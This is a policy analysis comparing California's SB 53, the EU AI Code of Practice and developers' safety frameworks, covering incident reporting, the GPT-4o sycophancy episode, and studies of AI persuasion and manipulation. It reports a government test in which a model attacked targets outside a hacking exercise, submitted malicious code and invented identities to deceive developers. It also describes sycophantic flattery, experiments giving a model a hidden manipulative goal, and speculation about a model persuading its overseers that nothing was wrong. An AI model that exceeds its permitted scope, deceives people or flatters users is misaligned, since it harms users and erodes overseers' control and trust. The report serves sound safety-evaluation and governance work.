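The final version was a compromise, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*. Fundamental rights are still not on the fixed list, but developers must consider them when they look for other systemic risks. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, welcomed the provisions on fundamental rights. He added that the framework's credibility would depend on robust oversight by the AI Office, the Commission body in charge of general-purpose models.

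Oversight matters because the condition about high-impact capabilities remains. A developer has to consider discrimination, but it can conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced models and stop there. If the AI Office accepts brief explanations for that conclusion, the final Code may differ little from the third draft. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, this is far more than a penalty under SB 53.

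### Assessment in advance and reporting afterwards

Both California and the EU require developers to report some incidents involving harms that they did not have to assess in advance.

In California, a developer must report any harm that results from a catastrophic risk. It must also report a loss of control over a frontier model, or unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if either causes death or bodily injury to even one person. If no harm has occurred, the developer must report an incident only when a model deceives it to undermine its controls over the model, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

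The EU Code's list of serious incidents is considerably longer. The deadline for a first report depends on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a person's death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

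A developer might therefore decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk and still have to report a case in which its model led to unlawful discrimination. The Center for Democracy & Technology cited this reporting duty in arguing that the advance assessment should include fundamental rights.

The two approaches also differ when a thief copies a frontier model's weights but nobody has been harmed yet. The EU Code counts this as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer would have five days to report it. SB 53 would not require a report, because legislators narrowed certain categories of incident to those that result in actual harm. This is arguably a mistake for stolen weights, since a warning is most useful before anyone misuses them.

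### Four invented events

The laws are easier to compare when applied to the same events. In each case below, a large developer's frontier model plays a material part. The developer offers the model in both California and the EU and has signed the EU Code.

| Event | Catastrophic risk in California? | Advance assessment under the EU Code? | Report under the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals defraud 600,000 people of $2,000 each | No; humans direct the model | Probably, as harmful manipulation | Yes, within 15 days |
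| A human-directed cyberattack costs hospitals $300 million | No; the loss is too small and humans direct the model | Yes, as cyber offence | Yes, within two or five days |
| A covert campaign tries to swing an election | No; there are no casualties or property losses | Yes, as harmful manipulation | Only if it leads to a listed harm |
| A police drone injures 60 protesters with irritant | Probably not; it depends on human control and the seriousness of the injuries | Probably not | Yes, if an injury is serious |

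The fraud takes $1.2 billion in total, which is above California's threshold, and theft by false pretences is on the state's list of model conduct. But the criminals are directing the model, so the human oversight condition excludes the case. If they had set the model running and left it alone, the outcome would depend on whether the 600,000 thefts counted as a single incident. The earlier draft of SB 53 would probably have covered them as one "scheme", but legislators removed that word, so the developer would have a good argument that the final law does not cover them.

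The fraud fits the EU's description of harmful manipulation fairly well because it uses deception against a large population. The wording is not limited to politics. Even if a developer argued that the drafters had political influence in mind, it would still have to consider economic security when it looked for other systemic risks.

The hospital attack fails two of California's conditions. It would meet the severity threshold if the disruption to treatment killed or seriously injured more than 50 patients, but it would still be excluded because humans directed it. Under the EU Code, the developer should have assessed the risk of such attacks before release. The developer would have two days to report the attack if it irreversibly disrupted the hospitals' operation, and probably five days otherwise.

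The two texts differ most clearly on the election campaign. California's definition counts only deaths, injuries and property damage, so it excludes damage to democracy of any size. The EU Code mentions democratic processes in its description of harmful manipulation, a risk that OpenAI handles mainly by watching for misuse after release. But the Code's list of reportable incidents might not cover a campaign that misled millions of voters without breaking a law on fundamental rights.

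Whether the drone case counts depends on the details. Sixty injuries meet California's threshold only if more than 50 are serious, and irritant often causes pain that passes within hours. If an officer decides when to spray, the case is excluded because a human is overseeing the drone. If the drone sprays without a human decision, a court would have to decide whether a human who did the same would be guilty of assault, and police can lawfully use some force. The federal exemption would not cover a city police force, but it could cover federal agents acting lawfully. If the drone had escaped its operator's control, the developer would have to report even one injury to California.

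Under the EU's Code, 60 injuries at one protest are probably too local to have a significant impact on the EU market, so the developer would not have had to assess this risk in advance. It would still have to report the event if the model's involvement led to serious harm to even one protester's health. In practice, a police drone might well run on a small, specialised model, in which case neither SB 53 nor the Code would apply.

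## Does a rule's scope change what gets tested?

Scope seems to affect which tests can stop a release more than it affects which tests developers run. OpenAI and Anthropic now routinely test for emotional harms that have no threshold in their safety frameworks, and OpenAI added several of these tests after a public failure without changing its framework. But some developers say regulation makes them run tests they would otherwise skip. The studies that count tests and disclosures mainly show patterns, and none isolates the effect of a rule's scope.

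### What companies promise to look for

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

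Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four risk domains, and most did not explain why they left others out. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk but did not show how the excluded risks failed to meet them. All twelve companies scored between 0 and 10 per cent on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. The frameworks therefore offer little assurance that anyone will look for a new harm outside the listed domains. The EU Code, by contrast, requires signatories to search for further systemic risks.

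Sometimes the available science determines the scope. Cohere explained that it left out autonomy and self-replication because research on their likelihood was still immature.

The scores measure companies' promises rather than their tests. Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for practices that appear only in other documents, such as the open-ended search for failures that Anthropic described in 2022. A company may also do less than it promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The assessment predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

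### Public benchmarks lean the other way

Public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, focus on almost the opposite harms from the frameworks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. Five were common in leading developers' public documents, and the sixth was a newer test, Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers used a language model to label each question with the abilities and tendencies that the EU Code lists. They chose the model after comparing its labels with human experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions, where the two agreed well.

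| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Stating falsehoods as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber ability | 31 |
| CBRN ability | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research | 0 |

Some of these totals overstate what the benchmarks test. Most of the questions about falsehoods come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and the labelling treats a wrong answer as a made-up fact even if the model only lacked the relevant knowledge. One benchmark, BBQ, supplies 96 per cent of the questions about bias. Only about 0.3 per cent of all the questions test manipulation, persuasion or deception directly. Prandi and colleagues report a figure of 88.2 per cent for harmful manipulation because they also count questions about falsehoods and bias.

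The zeros do not mean that developers ignore loss of control, because the study excludes private tests and specialist evaluations by outside groups. It also leaves out SecureBio, a set of biology tests that OpenAI and Anthropic both use, according to the researchers' survey of company documents.

Ease of measurement is a better explanation for this pattern than narrow safety rules, which can't have caused it because five of the six benchmarks appeared before the first safety frameworks in 2023. A researcher can write a question about a stereotype, mark the right answer and give it to any model. To test whether a model evades oversight, someone has to build a simulated workplace with tools, rules and opportunities to cheat. Publishing a detailed exam on biological weapons could also help people make them.

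### What developers report about social harms

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made the largest count of company disclosures. They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labellers and moderators. A report scored 0 on a subject if it did not mention an evaluation and 3 if it gave enough detail to interpret the results.

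Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in effort. The researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of these subjects, so they would have missed any study that covered none of them, but they included developers' reports whether or not they covered any.

Environmental reporting fell from an average of 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, but rose to 1.09 the next quarter. Some quarterly figures are based on only a few models, and the mix of developers changed, but the study also found declines within companies. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

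Environmental reporting dropped markedly after the third quarter of 2023, just as the first safety frameworks appeared, but the study cannot show that tests for catastrophic harm displaced other work. It leaves out joint evaluations with groups such as METR and the UK's AI institute because those concern subjects like biosecurity, so its data cannot show whether biosecurity testing grew as reporting on bias shrank.

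The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, whose accounts point to commercial and political motives. One said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". Another said that companies stayed silent about the environment to avoid looking bad. Sensitive content was the best-reported subject, which interviewees linked to companies' fear for their reputations. One developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This is direct testimony that a rule can cause testing, but it comes from one person, who did not name a rule.

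Comparing companies gives at best weak evidence that frameworks matter. Cohere, whose framework covers discrimination, averaged 1.83 for reporting on bias, compared with 1.47 for OpenAI and 1.22 for Anthropic. But Google scored 2.0 even though it has no discrimination threshold. These averages also include models released before the companies had frameworks.

*Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, gives a clearer counterexample. It reports a manual check of public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Only OpenAI's cards for its two Sora video models had sections devoted to child safety. Google's cards for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 reported no evaluation of that risk, and several popular products, including Midjourney, had no public card. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Google's has a threshold for child sexual abuse material, so their scope cannot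 explain why the two companies' cards differ. OpenAI's earlier card for DALL-E 3 did not cover the risk either. A company may test for this material without publishing anything about it.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, which it credits to Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

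The problem probably came from a combination of training changes. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could reward flattery. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

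OpenAI tested the update before release. Automated test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. But the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model can harm someone who has no bad intentions.

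The company went ahead with the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Sycophancy was not a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework, so the failure did not result from a change in scope. But OpenAI conceded that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it tracked. This is consistent with the claim that companies neglect what their rules leave out, but also with the simpler explanation that companies track the risks they already know how to review.

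OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them perfectly and user trials looked good. OpenAI was therefore willing to act on rougher evidence for harms outside the Preparedness Framework than it requires for adding a harm to the framework.

### The tests that followed

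By August 2025 OpenAI was comparing its models on sycophancy and emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 improved on both, and that it gave poor responses in mental health emergencies more than 25 per cent less often than GPT-4o.

OpenAI already tested routinely for replies about suicide and self-harm. In October, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania to the standard tests for future releases (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). More than 170 clinicians helped with the work. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 750,000 people among 500 million users.

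OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the first scores. A score of 1 means that none of the model's replies broke company policy.

| Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health (new test) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm, intent (existing test) | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Violent wrongdoing (existing test) | 0.782 | 0.834 |

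The August model did far worse on the two new tests than on the existing ones. A low first score is partly a result of the design, because OpenAI deliberately fills these tests with conversations that its existing models handle badly. The lack of earlier testing may also have contributed to the model's poor behaviour. Clinicians also found 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers about emotional reliance than GPT-4o gave. They agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of judgements about sensitive conversations, which suggests that these harms are hard to measure.

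Still, how measurable a harm is depends partly on how much effort people have put into measuring it. OpenAI had usable tests within six months of the GPT-4o failure.

OpenAI's system cards still include the emotional tests. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August ChatGPT models, reports scores for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in long simulated conversations. It also introduces separate tests for users under 18. Its contents list has no heading for sycophancy, although OpenAI may test for it without publishing the results.

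The same card shows that OpenAI can still release a model after a bad score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on the simulated self-harm conversations, a statistically significant drop from 0.967 for the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway because experiments with real users had not shown more undesirable replies. This is in tension with OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches on imperfect measurements even when user trials look good. But the 2026 experiments measured harmful replies, which is much better evidence of safety than whether users liked the model. OpenAI also committed to keep monitoring the model after launch and to investigate why the two results differed.

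*Protecting well-being of users* describes Anthropic's evaluations of sycophancy and of conversations about suicide and self-harm. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in the previous Sonnet model, but slightly more replies that were too discouraging or moralising. A company that tested only for sycophancy could miss that side effect.

Anthropic's tests have also found failures that did not prevent a release. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It dealt with this mainly by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai, its own chat service, while it worked on better training for later models. Those instructions would not automatically protect people who use the model through another company's product. Anthropic still included user wellbeing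 and bias in its standard tests in September, when it reported mixed results for Mythos 5.1.

### Government testers with new names

Government testing bodies have also changed their scope. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its examples of these risks included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The new remit therefore covered fewer social harms but still included crimes far too small to count as catastrophic under California's law. The institute also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

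The institute kept working on harms less obviously related to security after its name changed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, discussed weapons, hacking and loss of control, as well as people's use of AI for emotional support.

One of the institute's recent tests was prompted more directly by events than by its remit. After AI models attacked real open-source software projects, the institute built a simulation to see whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same. In the set-up OpenAI describes in Astra's system card, the model had to solve a difficult hacking exercise in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise, including by submitting malicious code and inventing identities to deceive developers. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, this happened in 2 of 500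 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it is unclear how it would behave in a real one.

The US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The centre's new mandate emphasised demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, along with the security of foreign AI systems. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its staff compared the models' abilities with those of American models, tested how easily attackers could hijack them, and measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives.

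The American change probably affected which models the centre examined more than which dangerous abilities it tested. In late 2024, before the renaming, the US and UK institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, concentrating on biology, hacking and software development. The test for Chinese government narratives is more likely to be an effect of the new mandate, which specifically mentioned foreign influence through AI systems.

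### Scope and its rival explanations

The sycophancy episode comes closest to showing why a developer added a test. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Within a week of the model's public failure, the company announced that it was adding one in response. The framework did not change during that time. This is good evidence that an incident can lead a developer to test for a harm without any change in the framework's scope.

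The reasons for the October 2025 tests are harder to separate. OpenAI had already been researching emotional reliance before the GPT-4o update. In August 2025, the parents of an American teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility but committed to improving its responses to people in crisis. In October, California enacted a law on companion chatbots. Public criticism, the lawsuit, the new law and the company's own research could each have contributed, but the order of events isn't enough to tell how much.

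Ease of measurement explains only part of the evidence, because incentives matter even when a good measure exists. It accounts well for the public benchmarks, and Reuel and colleagues attribute sparse reporting on privacy partly to a lack of reliable methods. But a developer can record the electricity that a training run uses more easily than it can judge emotional dependence, and environmental reporting still declined while tests of emotional dependence became routine at OpenAI.

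Scope most clearly affects what happens after a test. Astra's possible Critical rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards, though the Hugging Face incident would have prompted some of them anyway. But when GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on self-harm, managers could weigh the result and still release the model.

A before-and-after comparison of one developer's testing would be more convincing if it also followed a harm whose status in the framework stayed the same. Suppose the developer published two tests for a newly added harm before the change and six afterwards, while its tests for the other harm rose from three to five. The best estimate of the effect of adding the harm would be two extra tests, the gain of four minus the other harm's gain of two. That estimate would be wrong if a scandal had drawn attention to only one of the harms.

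OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework in April 2025 allows a similar comparison in reverse. But a fall in published results would not prove that OpenAI was testing less for persuasion, because a company that drops a category might keep running the tests and stop publishing the results.

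## What happened to testing for persuasion and manipulation?

Companies have mostly published tests for persuasion and manipulation when their safety frameworks covered those risks. OpenAI rated its models for persuasion while its framework required this, and stopped after it dropped the category in April 2025. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September and had test results for its Gemini 3 Pro model by November. OpenAI has since put manipulation back on one of its lists because of European rules, but has set no risk tiers for it. The company argues that it can deal with influence campaigns better by watching how people use its models than by testing the models in advance. Its October 2026 report on two campaigns supports this view, but watching for campaigns does much less to address influence that arises in ordinary conversations.

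### OpenAI's persuasion scale

The first version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) adopted in December of that year, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. OpenAI was worried partly about cost. Very persuasive material normally takes people a lot of work, and a model could produce it for almost nothing. The framework therefore compared models with increasingly persuasive humans:

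- Low: the model persuades about as well as a low-quality article.
- Medium: it matches typical human persuasion, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with an ordinary person.
- High: it matches a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections.
- Critical: it can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower after safeguards. A High rating for persuasion would therefore have blocked a release until the company reduced the risk.

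OpenAI's February 2025 *GPT-4.5 system card* rates the model Medium for persuasion. One test measured how well GPT-4.5 could talk another AI model into giving it money, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 is better at convincing other AIs to give it money*. The article adds that OpenAI was already revising how it tested for real-world risks, such as the spread of misleading information at scale. OpenAI had good reason to revise its tests, because a model's success at getting money from another model is weak evidence of how it would affect voters.

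OpenAI dropped the category two months later. Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that the company would stop assessing models for persuasion before release. In Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the framework was for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

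The framework no longer had a scale for persuasion, so later system cards could not include a persuasion rating. OpenAI has since highlighted ratings in other domains. It treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are, so it may still test for this without publishing the results.

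OpenAI may have removed the risk because it could not measure it well, or because it wanted to avoid a High rating. The timing fits both explanations. OpenAI was dissatisfied with its tests, which supports the first, and its recent models had climbed to Medium, which fits the second. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them. No published evidence shows that OpenAI expected a High rating soon, so the second explanation is speculative.

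### Google's new level and OpenAI's new list

Google, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says a model reaches this level if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and if severe harm could reasonably result.

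Along with the new level, Google DeepMind had developed new evaluations that included studies with human participants, a representative said in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*. King (2026) confirms in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google bases its testing of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on such evaluations.

Google's researchers had published a classification of manipulative techniques in 2024, before the company set its threshold. The threshold gave their work a role in release decisions. Google may also have been responding to regulation, since the final EU Code, published before the threshold in the summer of 2025, included harmful manipulation on its compulsory list.

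The Code also led OpenAI to address manipulation again. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for its three other categories, but not yet for manipulation, which has no tiers. This is hard to reconcile with the Code, which expects an estimate for all four specified harms.

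The science is immature, but that does not fully explain why the tiers are missing. OpenAI has written tiers for loss of control, even though it also describes most of them as exploratory. Google calls its manipulation level exploratory too, but still tests for it. The companies seem to disagree about whether testing before release is very useful.

### Should companies watch users or test models?

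OpenAI preferred to monitor use after release. It also argued that persuasion did not meet its five criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for recording where content came from. An AI safety researcher outside the company, who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, broadly agreed. The researcher thought persuasion was hard to test in advance and more ambiguous than, for example, help with a chemical weapon.

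Thezvi accepted that a company could reasonably leave out harms that people can repair later, but doubted that persuasion would always be one of them. A sufficiently persuasive model might convince people, including those responsible for stopping it, that nothing was wrong. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research organisations, objected that persuasion could already be extremely dangerous for some people, such as children or those who know little about AI.

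OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, is a good test of the argument for monitoring. A Russian group ran a supposed research centre in Latin America through an invented woman called Mia Clark, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. An Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI rates the impact of campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

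Neither campaign seems to have depended on an unusually persuasive model. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They did use it to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to shut off the water to La Paz, which the government denied. The centre's local staff, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, produced much of its research themselves.

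A persuasion test would probably not have given warning of any of this. A fairly weak model can write an internal report or forge a letter. Getting the message to an audience is harder, as OpenAI's Ben Nimmo argued in 2024 in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the company's services had not significantly increased the audience of the campaigns it had found. The 2026 campaigns reached more people largely through front organisations, unwitting employees and real news outlets.

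The same report is much weaker evidence that monitoring is enough. The Iranian articles appeared for over a year, from July 2025 to October 2026, although the group may not have used ChatGPT throughout. The Bolivian government issued its denial in May, months before OpenAI announced the bans. And OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it has caught.

Also, each company can watch only its own services. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI reported a link between an operation that Anthropic had exposed and a group that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) describes Iranian state propagandists using Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. A group that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers may have no AI company watching it.

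OpenAI has therefore made a good case that monitoring is worthwhile and that tests would miss campaigns like these two. But a company can both monitor and test, as OpenAI does for cyberattacks. Testing before release would be most useful for campaigns in which a chatbot talks to its targets directly. Experiments on this kind of persuasion have found large effects.

### How persuasive are the models?

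*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments. They involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

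The version of GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted people's views by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and xAI's Grok 3 by 9.1. Conversation was considerably more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the model, by 52 per cent in the case of GPT-4.5. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point on average.

How a model was trained affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were about the same size. The researchers predicted a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from a hundredfold increase in computing power over the largest models of the time. A company that tests for persuasion only when it launches a new model could therefore miss a large change from a later update. An update also made GPT-4o sycophantic.

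Hackenburg and colleagues also raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9. They trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used that reply each time. Training Llama 3.1 8B took less than a hundredth of the computing power at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. A rule for frontier models would not cover it, even though it had become as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

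Newer experiments compared AI with skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited elite debaters, including four world champions, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and offered the most persuasive of them prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. This time the control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

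| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

AI's main advantage seems to be how much information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to write at human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants largely couldn't tell them apart.

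These results would have created a problem for OpenAI under its 2023 scale. Medium meant matching an ordinary person in conversation, and the AI systems clearly did better. High meant matching a "country-wide change agent", who presumably also has a reputation and an audience, so it is unclear whether the systems would have reached that level. None came close to Critical, which meant being able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Only 48 per cent of the people who initially disagreed with a position supported it after talking to AI, and the experiments did not ask them to act against their interests.

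Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

Persuasion can be honest, so these experiments do not measure manipulation specifically. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure manipulation directly for Google in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering people towards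 the riskier fund. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative techniques. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers told it to manipulate people, compared with 8.8 per cent when they gave it only the hidden goal. However, more manipulation often made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while attempts to malign a group were associated with more. A developer that only counted manipulative replies could therefore misjudge how much a model influences people.

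The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, and results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. Good results on one subject or in one country are therefore weak evidence of safety elsewhere.

### From opinion points to deaths or dollars

Frameworks and laws measure severe harm in deaths or money, and a shift of a few points on an opinion scale is hard to convert into either.

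Suppose a campaign uses a chatbot to discuss a vaccine with 10 million people. If 1 per cent of them refuse the vaccine as a result, and the disease kills one in 1,000 of those who refuse, 100 people die, which is twice California's threshold of 50. If 0.3 per cent refuse, 30 people die, which is below the threshold. An average shift of two points in attitudes could accompany either outcome, because people can change their opinion without changing what they do. The deaths would probably not count in California anyway, since they would not come from a single incident.

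Money seems easier to measure. In the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21p per person, compared with 7p for professional canvassers. At that rate, it would take nearly five billion conversations to increase donations by £1 billion. But a fraudster would ask for far more than £1, and nobody knows how well the result applies to someone's life savings. Researchers cannot ethically cause serious losses to find out, which is one reason Akbulut and colleagues used small sums.

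Elections are harder still, because a campaign might change 20,000 votes and decide a close race, but any deaths would then depend on what the winner did in office. The opposing campaign may also have a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution in both papers that people in paid studies may be more attentive than voters would be. For mass persuasion, a campaign's reach can matter more than how persuasive each conversation is.

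These difficulties do not rule out a threshold for persuasion. OpenAI based both its biology thresholds and its 2023 persuasion levels on a judgement that a certain level of ability could lead to severe harm, not on a calculation of deaths. That judgement is easier to defend for biology because one release of a pathogen could kill thousands of people, while persuasion usually does harm through many people's separate decisions.

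### Campaigners and ordinary conversations

A chatbot's answers about politics, health or money may influence people even when nobody is using it to change their minds. OpenAI can ban the account of a campaigner who uses a model to persuade people, but that doesn't help if the model itself gives slanted answers to millions of ordinary users.

The frameworks deal mainly with campaigners, and they differ in which methods they cover. The table gives the most natural reading of each text.

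| Text | Campaigner creates material with a model | Campaigner has a model talk to people | Influence in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Partly; the levels measured ability, whoever used it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | No | No | No |
| Google's manipulation level | Probably not | Yes | No |
| EU Code | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer identifies it as a further systemic risk |
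| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, without tiers | Yes, without tiers | Probably not |

Google's level covers changes in belief "over the course of interactions with the model". The Russian campaign would probably have fallen outside it, because the campaign's targets saw forged documents and fake recordings and did not talk to a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues also leave out the use of models to write campaign material. OpenAI's monitoring covers that use but not ordinary conversations. For those, the company relies on its rules for model behaviour and on tests such as those for emotional reliance.

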